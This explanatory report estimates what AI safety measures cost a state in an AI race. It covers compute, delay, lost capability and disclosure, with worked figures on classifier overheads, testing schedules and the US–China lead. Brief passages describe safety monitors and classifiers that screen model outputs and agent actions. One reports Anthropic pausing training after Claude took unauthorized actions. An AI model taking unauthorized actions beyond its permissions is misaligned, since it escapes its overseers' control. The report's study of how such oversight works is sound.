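# What AI safety costs a state in a race: compute, time, capability and disclosure

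## The four costs, and what they are compared with

A safety measure is anything people do to make an AI system safer that they would not do otherwise, such as extra training, testing, safeguards, inspection or a pause. Its safety cost is what it takes from a state. Much of the literature calls this the alignment tax or safety tax. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to try to do what people want from it. The size of the cost matters most to a state racing a rival, because the rival may gain any advantage the state gives up.

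A single total for the cost of safety work can hide how long the work takes. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that the American company OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost about 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. That figure includes researchers and paid human raters as well as computing power. Yet the work took about nine months, because it ran through seven steps in a row: collecting prompts, collecting model answers written by people, training on those answers, collecting people's comparisons of rival outputs, training a second model to predict the comparisons, training the main model to score well on the predictions, and having people evaluate the result. Four of the seven steps consist of people reading and writing, and ten times as many chips would have done little to speed them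 up. An official who saw only the percentage would probably approve the project, but if a rival were eight months behind, a nine-month delay could lose the lead.

(By the time of writing, Leike thought three months would do, since OpenAI could reuse data and code. The saving may not last, because more capable models will need new methods.)

### The baseline

The baseline is what the same state would have built and used, and when, without the safety measure. If a government requires three months of testing, and a system goes into use in September instead of June, the cost in time is three months. It is still three months if a rival had an equal system running in April, because the state would have been behind the rival even without the testing. The cost is only one month if the data centre for the system was not going to open until August, because the system could not have gone into use before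 then.

The baselines also change over time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported that the amount of new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. A measure that uses a fixed number of chips therefore uses a shrinking share of the total, while one that uses a fixed percentage needs more chips every quarter.

Many authors use a different baseline, an AI system with no alignment work at all. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* does this, and Leike likewise measures lost performance against the raw model. This baseline is odd for a commercial product. When people rated answers to ordinary requests, they preferred a small InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when the raw model's prompt included worked examples.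 OpenAI therefore had good commercial reasons to do that training whether or not it cared about safety. Measured against what the company would have done anyway, the safety cost excludes most of the nine months and includes only the work OpenAI did for safety alone, such as adding restrictions on content.

The baseline is itself an estimate, and competent people can disagree about it, so an estimate of safety cost is close to useless if it doesn't state its baseline.

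### The four costs

Compute cost is the chips and running time that the safety measure uses and that could have gone to something else. If a state has 100,000 advanced chips and sets aside 4,000 of them to run a model that checks another model's output, the compute cost is 4% of its chips.

Calendar cost is the delay, in days or months, before people can use a system or start on the next one. A four-week test can delay release by four weeks even if it uses only a hundred chips.

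Capability cost covers the tasks that the safer system does worse, more slowly or not at all. Training the first InstructGPT lowered its scores on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most, but not all, of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 is a plainer case. Leike reports that its cautious safeguards interfered with some legitimate uses. Two competitors with fewer safeguards, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, attracted more users, though they also differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways.

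Disclosure cost is the harm a state suffers from what outsiders learn through a safety measure. For example, a foreign inspector who visits a data centre to confirm that a training run has stopped also sees how many chips the building holds.

The four costs have no common unit. Compute can be counted in chips and time in months, but how much capability is lost depends on which tasks the state cares about, and disclosure has no natural unit.

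### Where the idea came from

The earliest version was about time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued in February 2017 that a careful project to build an aligned advanced AI would take significantly longer than one that cut every corner, even if both had the same ideas and similar computing power. The careful project would need at least 50% more serial time (time spent on steps that cannot run side by side) or two more years, whichever is less. Yudkowsky based this largely on analogy with other engineering where failure is very expensive, such as space probes and secure operating systems. It is a reasonable working premise, but nobody had measured the added time.

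The name came two years later. Wiktionary traces the first recorded use of *alignment tax* to a talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in August 2019, and credits the idea to Yudkowsky. Some bibliographies date the talk to 2020, the year of the transcript, but Christiano (2019) posted the slides in *AI alignment landscape* in October 2019. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He distinguished two responses, according to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter. People can help to pay the tax, by persuading important actors to accept it or by making agreements under which those actors accept it together. Or they can reduce it through technical research, by making alignable methods more competent or competent methods alignable.

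Machine-learning papers then used "alignment tax" more narrowly, to mean only lost performance, which is also how Wiktionary defines it. The *Alignment Tax* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, keeps the wider sense, which also includes developer time and extra computing power. A paper that reports a tax near zero may therefore have measured only capability.

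*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three ways a safe AI system could lose to an unsafe one. The safe system could perform relevant tasks less well, cost more to build or run, or arrive too late. Leike, working at a company, divided the cost of alignment similarly into three taxes. A performance tax is the ability lost compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a raw model into one that is aligned well enough to release.

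| Cost to the state | Kokotajlo | Leike |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost | Cost competitiveness, in part | Development tax, in part |
| Calendar cost | Date competitiveness | Time-to-deployment tax |
| Capability cost | Performance competitiveness | Performance tax |
| Disclosure cost | Absent | Absent |

The top row is only a loose match because both authors group chips with other expenses. The four costs leave out money and staff. This is defensible for a large state, because it can usually raise money faster than it can get advanced chips, and a shortage of skilled people will mostly cause delay, which is already counted under time. A poorer state would want to include money and staff.

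The bottom row is empty because both authors had in mind developers whose systems compete with one another. Leike even argues that researchers should share progress on alignment freely, since everyone gains when AI is better aligned. That position is attractive among companies in one market, but a government with a military rival may see the same openness as a loss.

### Why a state counts differently from a company

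A company fears losing customers. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. A state can tolerate a product that is 10% more expensive, but it fears that a rival will gain a military, intelligence or economic advantage that it cannot win back. Kokotajlo considers stakes of this size, since the scenarios in that essay concern who controls the future. A state can also fear the technology itself. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks, data leaks and threats to political security, according to ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026).

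A state can also impose safety standards on its companies and buy the extra chips needed to meet them. Leike argues that companies in a competitive market cannot bear much of a tax unless someone enforces the same standard on all of them. A government can do that only within its borders, so a rule that affects every American laboratory equally may still leave all of them worse off relative to China.

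Another cost is the disclosure of secrets. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* argues that if alignment adds significant time, a careful group needs a lead of more than a year to spend on it, and enough secrecy to keep that lead. According to ABC News, the US government already accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model to imitate the capabilities of someone else's.

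Finally, private laboratories build the leading models, not either government, and a laboratory's loss can be very different from its country's. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If a safety measure had delayed Fable 5.2 by two months, Anthropic would have gone that long without sales of its best product. The United States would still have had GPT-6 Astra, so its capability cost would have been at most five points for two months. A rule that held back both companies would have set the country back further. The government also depends on the laboratories for many of the figures in an estimate like this one, and the laboratories have an interest in the answer.

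### The race in late 2026

The United States leads China in AI, but estimates of the lead vary. Bogaart and colleagues find that 72% of the world's AI computing power has landed in the United States since 2022, and about 10% in China. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a figure of up to nine months in late November. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3% in performance, the lowest on record. These figures need not conflict, since a few percent on a test can take months to gain. Positions also shift quickly. ABC News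 notes that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the relevant gap for a state considering a slowdown is instead the one that would remain if the United States slowed, because some Chinese capability derives from American models and smuggled chips. The raw lead (how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now) can therefore differ from the catch-up time (how long the follower would need if the leader stopped).

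### Three uses of chips

Chips in an AI programme do three kinds of work, and a safety measure can draw on any of them.

Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters from data. Safety training adds to it, usually at the end, as with InstructGPT.

Inference is running the finished model to do work. Safety measures that require extra inference can use a lot of compute because they add to every task. Leike proposes measuring lost performance by the extra inference needed to make up for it. If the safer model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, the extra inference, or tax, is 100%. If it needs four answers on one task in ten, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but counting only the three additional answers, as in the first example, gives 30%. Bogaart and colleagues note that chips can improve at inference by much more than their raw calculating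 speed suggests, so comparing chips for this work also needs care.

Research means the experiments that determine what the next training run will look like. Moving chips from inference to safety work reduces the service a state can provide today, while moving them from research may delay or weaken its next model. A very high tax can also be bearable in research. Leike imagines AI systems doing the alignment research for each new generation of models, at a computing cost equal to 1% of developing the new model. If using only aligned systems for that research adds a tax of 1,000%, the cost rises from 1% to 11%, which a well-funded programme could afford. This holds only if the performance tax on the new generation is not much higher than on the old one, because otherwise the taxes compound from one generation to the next.

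## Estimating the computing power

An estimate of the computing power that AI safety uses needs separate figures for training and testing, for inference, and for safety research, because the three grow at different rates.

### One model, then a bigger one

One-off work depends more on how carefully people want to shape and test a model than on the model's size. Leike called the 5–20% guess for InstructGPT "pretty rough" and gave no breakdown, but added in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the same improvement would have taken about as much effort on a model ten times larger or smaller. If a model cost ten times as much to develop, the same effort would be 0.5–2% of the total. In practice the share probably falls more slowly, because Leike expects companies to put larger teams on models that cost more.

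A safety measure that runs every time a model is used needs computing power in proportion to that use. A filter that adds 5% to the computing for each answer requires 5% more inference chips, whether a company runs a thousand or a million.

Safety research is harder to attribute to any one model. Leike argues that the research needed to find a method that would align all future systems should not count against today's models, which do not need such a method. A state can avoid this problem by counting the chips used for safety research each year.

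The figures below are invented. They cover one year for each of two models, in thousands of chip-months (one chip running for a month).

| Invented figures | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 1,000 |
| Inference | 100 | 4,000 |
| Capability research | 200 | 1,000 |
| **Baseline total** | **400** | **6,000** |
| Safety training and tests (fixed) | 5 | 5 |
| Monitoring (5% of inference) | 5 | 200 |
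| Safety research (5% of capability research) | 10 | 50 |
| **Compute cost** | **20 (5.0%)** | **255 (4.3%)** |

Safety takes nearly the same total share of compute in the two models, but the make-up of that share differs. From the first model to the second, safety training and tests fall from 5% of the training run to 0.5%, while monitoring rises from a quarter of the compute used for safety to more than three quarters. If engineers could cut monitoring to 1% of inference, the second model's safety compute would fall to 1.6% of the baseline. If monitoring took 20%, it would be 14%. Estimates for a widely used model should therefore focus mostly on the running overhead.

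### Required tests

Scott Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimated the cost of the kind of testing that recent American bills would require of the largest developers, such as checking whether a model can hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons. Alexander put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already do similar tests, at about $5 million and $15 million, then rounded the total up to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. That is at most 0.1% of the $25–75 billion that training GPT-6 is expected to cost.

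Alexander then asked some people at AI laboratories whether this estimate seemed right. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. Alexander allowed perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, which would include outside audits and checks on where chips are.

The $25 million figure has some support, because two real organisations do the work for less. The training cost it is divided by has much weaker support, because it was a forecast. If the training run had cost $2.5 billion, the same tests would have cost 1% of that, before any allowance for staff or delay. The tenfold increase comes from an informal poll of unnamed people, so 1% is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

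### Running overheads

The best-documented ongoing use of computing power for safety is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These are additional models that check users' prompts and the main model's answers and block dangerous exchanges, chiefly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that the first version added 23.7% to the computing power needed for inference, so Anthropic would have needed about 124 chips to do the work of 100. That figure already reflected the saving from building the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also assumed efficient engineering, such as storing the results for text the classifier had already processed.

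The 2026 successor adds roughly 1% to the compute used, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the overhead was reduced. The team first built a single classifier that reads each answer together with the question, which used about 50% more compute than the old pair. They then added a first-stage classifier that uses about a third as much compute as the single one, screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious tenth. If the first check takes one unit of compute and the second takes three, 100 exchanges take 100 units at the first stage and 30 at the second. The single classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the whole two-stage system, though newer models and better engineering would have cut the single classifier's compute to a third anyway.

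By then the first stage used 77% of the system's computing power, so the team replaced it with a probe, a small calculation that reuses numbers the main model already produces while it writes. The final system uses about a fortieth as much computing power as the single classifier. As a rough check, 23.7% raised by half is about 36%, and a fortieth of that is 0.9%, close to Anthropic's figure.

Anthropic calculated the 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large model. A classifier of the same size would take a bigger share of a smaller model's computing. The figure also excludes the one-off work of generating training examples and training the classifiers, which belongs on the first line of the account.

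Newer kinds of monitoring can take far more computing power. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing (Constantin, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026). That is close to where Anthropic's classifiers started, and the overhead may fall in the same way. But screening uses little computing when a simple check can clear most of the traffic, and an AI agent's long task may be harder to clear than a question about chemistry. Anthropic's own monitoring of agents blocked only about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). This is somewhat encouraging, but a low rate of blocked actions does not show that a monitor using less computing would have caught the same ones.

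### Safety research

Anthropic is one of the few laboratories that have published the share of computing power they use for safety research. It proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in September 2026, that laboratories report how they allocate their computing power. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

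Safety research uses an estimated 6% of Anthropic's research computing. If research took half of the company's chips, safety research would take 3% of the total. The economist Li Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that the estimate rests on best-effort labels for a single week. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing than frontier training, so the share is a poor measure of total safety effort. For example, a laboratory could double its safety staff with little change in the share.

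OpenAI made a much larger pledge in July 2023, when it promised to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to aligning AI systems far more capable than people. The amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's computing power would shrink as the company acquired more chips. If OpenAI's stock of chips doubled every year, the pledged chips would make up 1.25% of the stock after four years.

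OpenAI seems not to have given the team even the share of computing power it promised. Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, less than a year after announcing it. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

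Outsiders had no accounts to check the promise against, and they would struggle to check such a promise now. Anthropic assesses its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to its stock-market filing, which Gan quotes. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no amount for safety research. A government that wanted to require a share, such as 25% for published safety research, would first have to make the companies record how much computing power goes to each use.

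### What else the chips could do

The opportunity cost of using a chip is the value of what it would otherwise have done, which is zero if the chip would have been idle. Few chips are idle at the leading laboratories. According to Gan, Anthropic stated in its filing that demand for computing has historically exceeded its available capacity.

The same number of chips is also worth more to a state that has fewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state has a million advanced chips, its rival has 100,000, and a safety measure needs 10,000 in either country. The measure takes 1% of the first state's chips and 10% of its rival's. If the value of a state's AI work rises with the square root of its number of chips, the form that Gan uses for services to customers, the first state loses 0.5% of that value and its rival loses 5%. In absolute terms, the rival loses about three times as much,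 because it has to stop more valuable work.

A measure that takes a fixed percentage of chips treats the two states more evenly. If both adopt it, the ratio of their computing power stays the same, and if only the leader does, the ratio falls slightly. Alexander puts US computing power at ten times China's and calculates that losing 2% of it would lower the ratio to about 9.8. Export policy has a far larger effect. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China.

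### When chips become dearer

Scarcity also affects how much safety a developer chooses to buy. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as the system gets stronger. Safety means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means four to one, or an 80% chance. Each developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance.

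When chips become more expensive, developers buy fewer for both safety and capability. Using fewer chips for safety makes a disaster more likely, but less capable systems are easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, more expensive computing raises safety if θ is greater than α/β and lowers it if θ is smaller.

If α and β both equal 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. Suppose a price rise leads a developer to halve both kinds of spending. The odds of avoiding a disaster are then multiplied by 0.5^(α − θβ). If θ is 1.5, the odds improve by 19%, and an 80% chance becomes 83%. If θ is 0.5, they worsen by 16%, and the 80% chance drops to 77%. An official who expects a chip shortage to make developers more careful is therefore assuming that θ is high, but nobody has measured θ for advanced AI. The rule comes from solving the model for many sets of numbers, without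 a general proof, and the model leaves out staff, data and the option of quitting the race.

In a real race, the price of computing often changes for only one side, as when the United States restricts chip exports to China. The model gives no simple rule for this case. If one developer's computing is cheap enough, its rivals cannot compete and it can be very safe. But a small advantage can reduce safety, because the trailing developer may cut safety to catch up. The better result also assumes a fixed prize, so it weakens if a state values having stronger AI sooner for its own sake. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the model, Jensen concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work better.

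### Who gives up the chips

Gan asks whether a laboratory that devotes more chips to safety research should take them from customers or from capability research, a question that Jensen and colleagues leave aside. In Gan's model, capability research starts with 50% of the chips, safety research with 5% and customers with 45%. The model covers the 18 months between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts at everything.

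Taking chips from customers reduces the services they receive but delays nothing. Taking them from capability research spares customers at first and gives safety researchers more time, but it delays every later model. Each percentage point of chips taken from research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. The better choice depends on what happens to the research chips after the period. If they can all go to customers, delay does more harm and the chips should come from customers. If customers cannot use the research chips, some should come from research too. The better choice changes when customers' share of chips after the period is about 63.5%.

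The best source of computing for safety also depends on how much of its computing the laboratory already puts into capability research. Above about 64%, one percentage point makes so little difference to the pace of that research that the laboratory gives up less by taking computing from research in either case. In the estimates Gan collects, OpenAI put about three quarters of its computing budget into research and development in 2024, but only about half in 2025. Anthropic spent at least 73% of its computing budget on something other than paying customers in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow capability work before it rations customers further. That is plausible, although the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

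In the model, more safety research brings large but diminishing gains. Doubling it from 5% to 10% of chips speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, safety research can rise to nearly 15% of chips, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Using more of that same allowance early lowers the chance to 51%, because customers lose less while chips are fewer and models weaker, and early discoveries protect everything that follows. Gan takes the 75% from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are useful for comparing ways to allocate chips but of little use for judging how dangerous AI is.

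For a state, "customers" would include its ministries, armed forces and companies. Taking chips from them keeps the next model on schedule but reduces what the country can do with the current one. Gan's model cannot show whether a rival would exploit a delay or this reduced capability, because it represents the rival only as a 12-month limit on any delay.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to count staff and delay as computing power. Alexander's 1% is mostly complexity, personnel and delay, so recording it as 1% of a country's chips and then adding a month for testing counts the delay twice. The computing part is at most the original 0.1%, and probably less, since the two nonprofits' budgets also pay salaries. Leike's 5–20% has the same problem.

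People also add percentages of different totals. If a filter uses 1% of inference computing, safety research uses 6% of research computing and tests use 0.1% of a training run, the sum of 7.1% is meaningless. The estimator has to convert each percentage into a number of chips, add those numbers, and divide by the total that matters to the decision. For a state, that total is much larger than one laboratory's. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* puts OpenAI's computing power at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit) and Anthropic's at probably over 1 million. A safety measure that uses 17,000 H100-equivalents takes 1% of OpenAI's computing power, at most about 0.6% of the two companies' combined, and a still smaller share of the country's.

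Spending is a poor measure of computing power when chip prices change. If the rent on a chip doubles, a laboratory that keeps the same thousand chips on safety research will report twice the spending and do no more research. An estimate in dollars should therefore give the price per chip and the date.

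## Estimating the delay

A safety measure often takes much longer to carry out than the delay it causes. A state loses time only when the measure pushes back the date when the state can use a system or start on the next one, and people can do a good deal of safety work while they wait for something else.

### The critical path

Engineers who schedule large projects look for the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, because it sets the finishing date. To find it, an estimator lists every step, notes which steps have to wait for others, and adds up the time each chain takes. The delay a safety measure causes is the length of the critical path with the measure minus its length without it.

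Suppose a defence ministry receives a newly trained model. Its engineers need six weeks to install the model on secure servers and teach staff to use it. The ministry also wants eight weeks of safety testing, which can start on the first day because it needs only the model. The model therefore goes into use after eight weeks instead of six. Testing adds only two weeks of delay because the first six weeks of it overlap with installation and staff training, which the ministry had to do anyway.

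Small changes to the plan alter the answer a great deal.

| Invented case | In use without tests | In use with tests | Calendar cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run alongside six weeks of installation | Week 6 | Week 8 | 2 weeks |
| Tests run alongside nine weeks of installation | Week 9 | Week 9 | None |
| Tests start only after six weeks of installation | Week 6 | Week 14 | 8 weeks |
| Tests run alongside installation and find a fault that takes four weeks to repair | Week 6 | Week 12 | 6 weeks |

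Testing after installation is sometimes unavoidable. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for an American federal law, recommends that evaluations for government use cover the system as deployed, with its safeguards and controls, rather than the model alone. Testers cannot finish such an evaluation until the system is set up.

Faster testing shortens the delay only up to a point. If the ministry hires more testers and cuts testing from eight weeks to six, it saves two weeks. Cutting testing further, to four weeks, saves no more time because installation is then the longest chain.

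An estimator also cannot find the total delay by adding up the delays from several measures. Suppose two eight-week tests run side by side and together cause a two-week delay. An official who attributes two weeks to each test will overstate the total, and one who asks how much time the ministry would save by dropping only one of them will get zero for each.

Comparing average times can also give the wrong delay. Suppose testing takes exactly six weeks, while installation takes either four or eight with equal odds. Testing delays the model by two weeks when installation takes four, and not at all when it takes eight. The average delay is therefore one week, even though testing and installation both average six weeks. The estimate should also include the average time spent on repairs. If one round of tests in four finds a fault that takes four weeks to repair, the ministry in the first example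 should expect a delay of three weeks instead of two.

Most of the InstructGPT project's seven steps needed the results of the one before, so nearly all the work was on the critical path. Leike adds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that each step usually needs several rounds of debugging. Reusing data and code later cut the project's length from nine months to three, though the steps stayed in the same order. An estimate based on a laboratory's first use of a method will therefore probably be too high for later uses, as long as the method still works. Leike also expected that people would eventually need AI systems to help them judge a model's answers to very hard tasks, and the tools for this were still under development. If a laboratory builds such tools while the model is still training, they need not add to the delay.

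### Release, use and the next training run

A news report that a company has "delayed" a model can refer to when the public gets the model, when the state or the laboratory starts using it, or when the next training run begins.

A late public release may not delay a state's own use of a model. Suppose a model finishes training in March, an intelligence service starts using it in April, and the developer plans to sell it from May. If extra safeguards against misuse by customers push the sale back to July, the intelligence service loses no time. The country's businesses wait two months longer, and the developer earns less money to spend on chips, so the delay still matters to a state that is worried about its economy. This assumes the service can get the model before its public release, which depends on its arrangements with the developer, a private company.

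Delaying the state's use of a model reduces what the state can do today. A delay to the laboratory's own use also matters, because researchers use their best models to help build the next ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes a rule that would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Customers would then get a new model before its developer could use it for research. The rule would slow work on every later model without delaying public release.

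Delaying the next training run delays the model it produces, and usually the models after that. The laboratory may recover some of the time by using chips it acquires during the delay. If its stock of chips doubles every nine months, it has about 11% more after six weeks, and a run that would have taken 90 days takes 81. A six-week delay to the start then delays the finish by less than five weeks, provided the laboratory doesn't use the extra chips to train a bigger model. The chips reserved for the run can do other work in the meantime, so an estimator who has counted the delay should not also count those chips as lost compute.

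### What Anthropic and OpenAI held back

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 affected all three dates. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that catch misuse, which has delayed some launches. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. It has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January.

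Anthropic wants the six weeks mainly to protect the new model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that no security incident prompted the decision.

The headlines were less clear. The title of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes a pause on release. A reader of Constantin's headline could easily conclude that the new model will come out in January, but that is the earliest Anthropic will start training it.

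The 14-day wait delays research by much less than 14 days, because researchers keep working with the older model. If the new model would make their work 10% faster, they could have done the same work in 12.7 days, so they lose a little over one day. If it would double their speed, they lose a week. The delay from such a rule therefore grows as AI does more of the research, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the waiting period may also get longer.

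An earlier pause at Anthropic had no fixed length. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported in September that the company had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. When the end of a pause depends on criteria like these, the estimate of the delay should be a range.

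OpenAI's main delay this autumn was to a model release. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. If OpenAI would have released GPT-6.2 then anyway, customers went without GPT-6.1 for between two and seven weeks, though they still had GPT-6 Astra. If engineers had to postpone GPT-6.2 to deal with the problems the tests found, that delay counts too. An outsider would need OpenAI's schedule from before the tests to tell which happened.

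Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is right for Anthropic but not for the United States, which still has the other companies' models. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also presented Anthropic's steps as the beginnings of a law for the whole American industry. Such a law would slow every leading company at once, so the delay would have to be compared with the country's lead over China.

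### Raw lead and catch-up time

The AI Futures Project estimates the American raw lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates the catch-up time, which is how long China would take to draw level if American progress halted, at about a year.

The two differ because of diffusion, the progress a trailing state makes by copying, stealing or learning from the leader's work. Chinese companies train their models on the output of American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American progress stopped, they would soon have little left to copy and would have to make the remaining progress themselves.

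In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) expresses this as a formula. G is the gap in capability between the two states, and G₀ is its size when the leader halts. Each month, the trailing state's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap, a, and diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, d, because a wider gap leaves more to copy.

1. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at a rate of a + dG per month.
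2. That rate equals d × (G + a/d). So the quantity G + a/d always shrinks in proportion to its own size, which means that it decays exponentially. After t months it equals (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−dt).
3. The trailing state draws level when G reaches zero, and the quantity has then fallen to a/d. This happens when e^(dt) = (G₀ + a/d) ÷ (a/d) = 1 + dG₀/a.
4. The term dG₀/a is the trailing state's progress from diffusion at the moment of the halt, divided by its progress from its own research. Call it u. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the catch-up time:

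T* = ln(1 + u) / d

The raw lead needs one more assumption, that the trailing state was keeping pace before the halt. Both states were then advancing by a + dG₀ a month, so the leader passed the trailing state's present position G₀ ÷ (a + dG₀) months ago. Dividing the catch-up time by this raw lead gives

T* / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

When the trailing state copies almost nothing, u is close to zero and the ratio is close to one, so the two measures agree. The more the state depends on copying, the more the measures differ.

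Take a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve. The ratio is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9, and d then comes to about 0.13. If the gap at the halt is 100 units, the trailing state's progress looks like this:

| Months after the halt | Gap left | Monthly progress from diffusion | Monthly progress from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.2 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
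| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

At its starting pace of 16.6 units a month, the trailing state would close the gap in six months. But it slows down, covering more than two thirds of the distance in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

These inputs are judgments. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from diffusion, and Gan works backwards to the share from the AI Futures Project's two figures. If catching up takes twelve months, a raw lead of six months implies that diffusion supplies 80% of the trailing state's progress, a lead of four months implies 94%, and a lead of eight months implies 58%. The formula shows how a six-month lead could give the United States a year before China catches up, but it isn't evidence that the United States has that long.

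Someone with an independent estimate of diffusion can run the calculation forwards. If s is the share of the trailing state's progress that comes from diffusion, the ratio simplifies to −ln(1 − s) / s. Someone who thinks half of China's progress comes from American work would multiply the raw lead by 1.39, so a six-month lead would mean a catch-up time of a little over eight months. I would trust this figure more than a bare guess at the catch-up time, since people can at least look for evidence about copying.

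The formula also assumes that the trailing state's own research never speeds up. In Gan's fuller model, where both sides keep adding chips and better AI speeds up research, a trailing state six months behind with as many chips as the leader catches up in only 4.4 months. Catch-up time can also shrink during a pause. If both states pause but keep adding chips, the twelve-month catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Estimates of catch-up time therefore become outdated and need a date.

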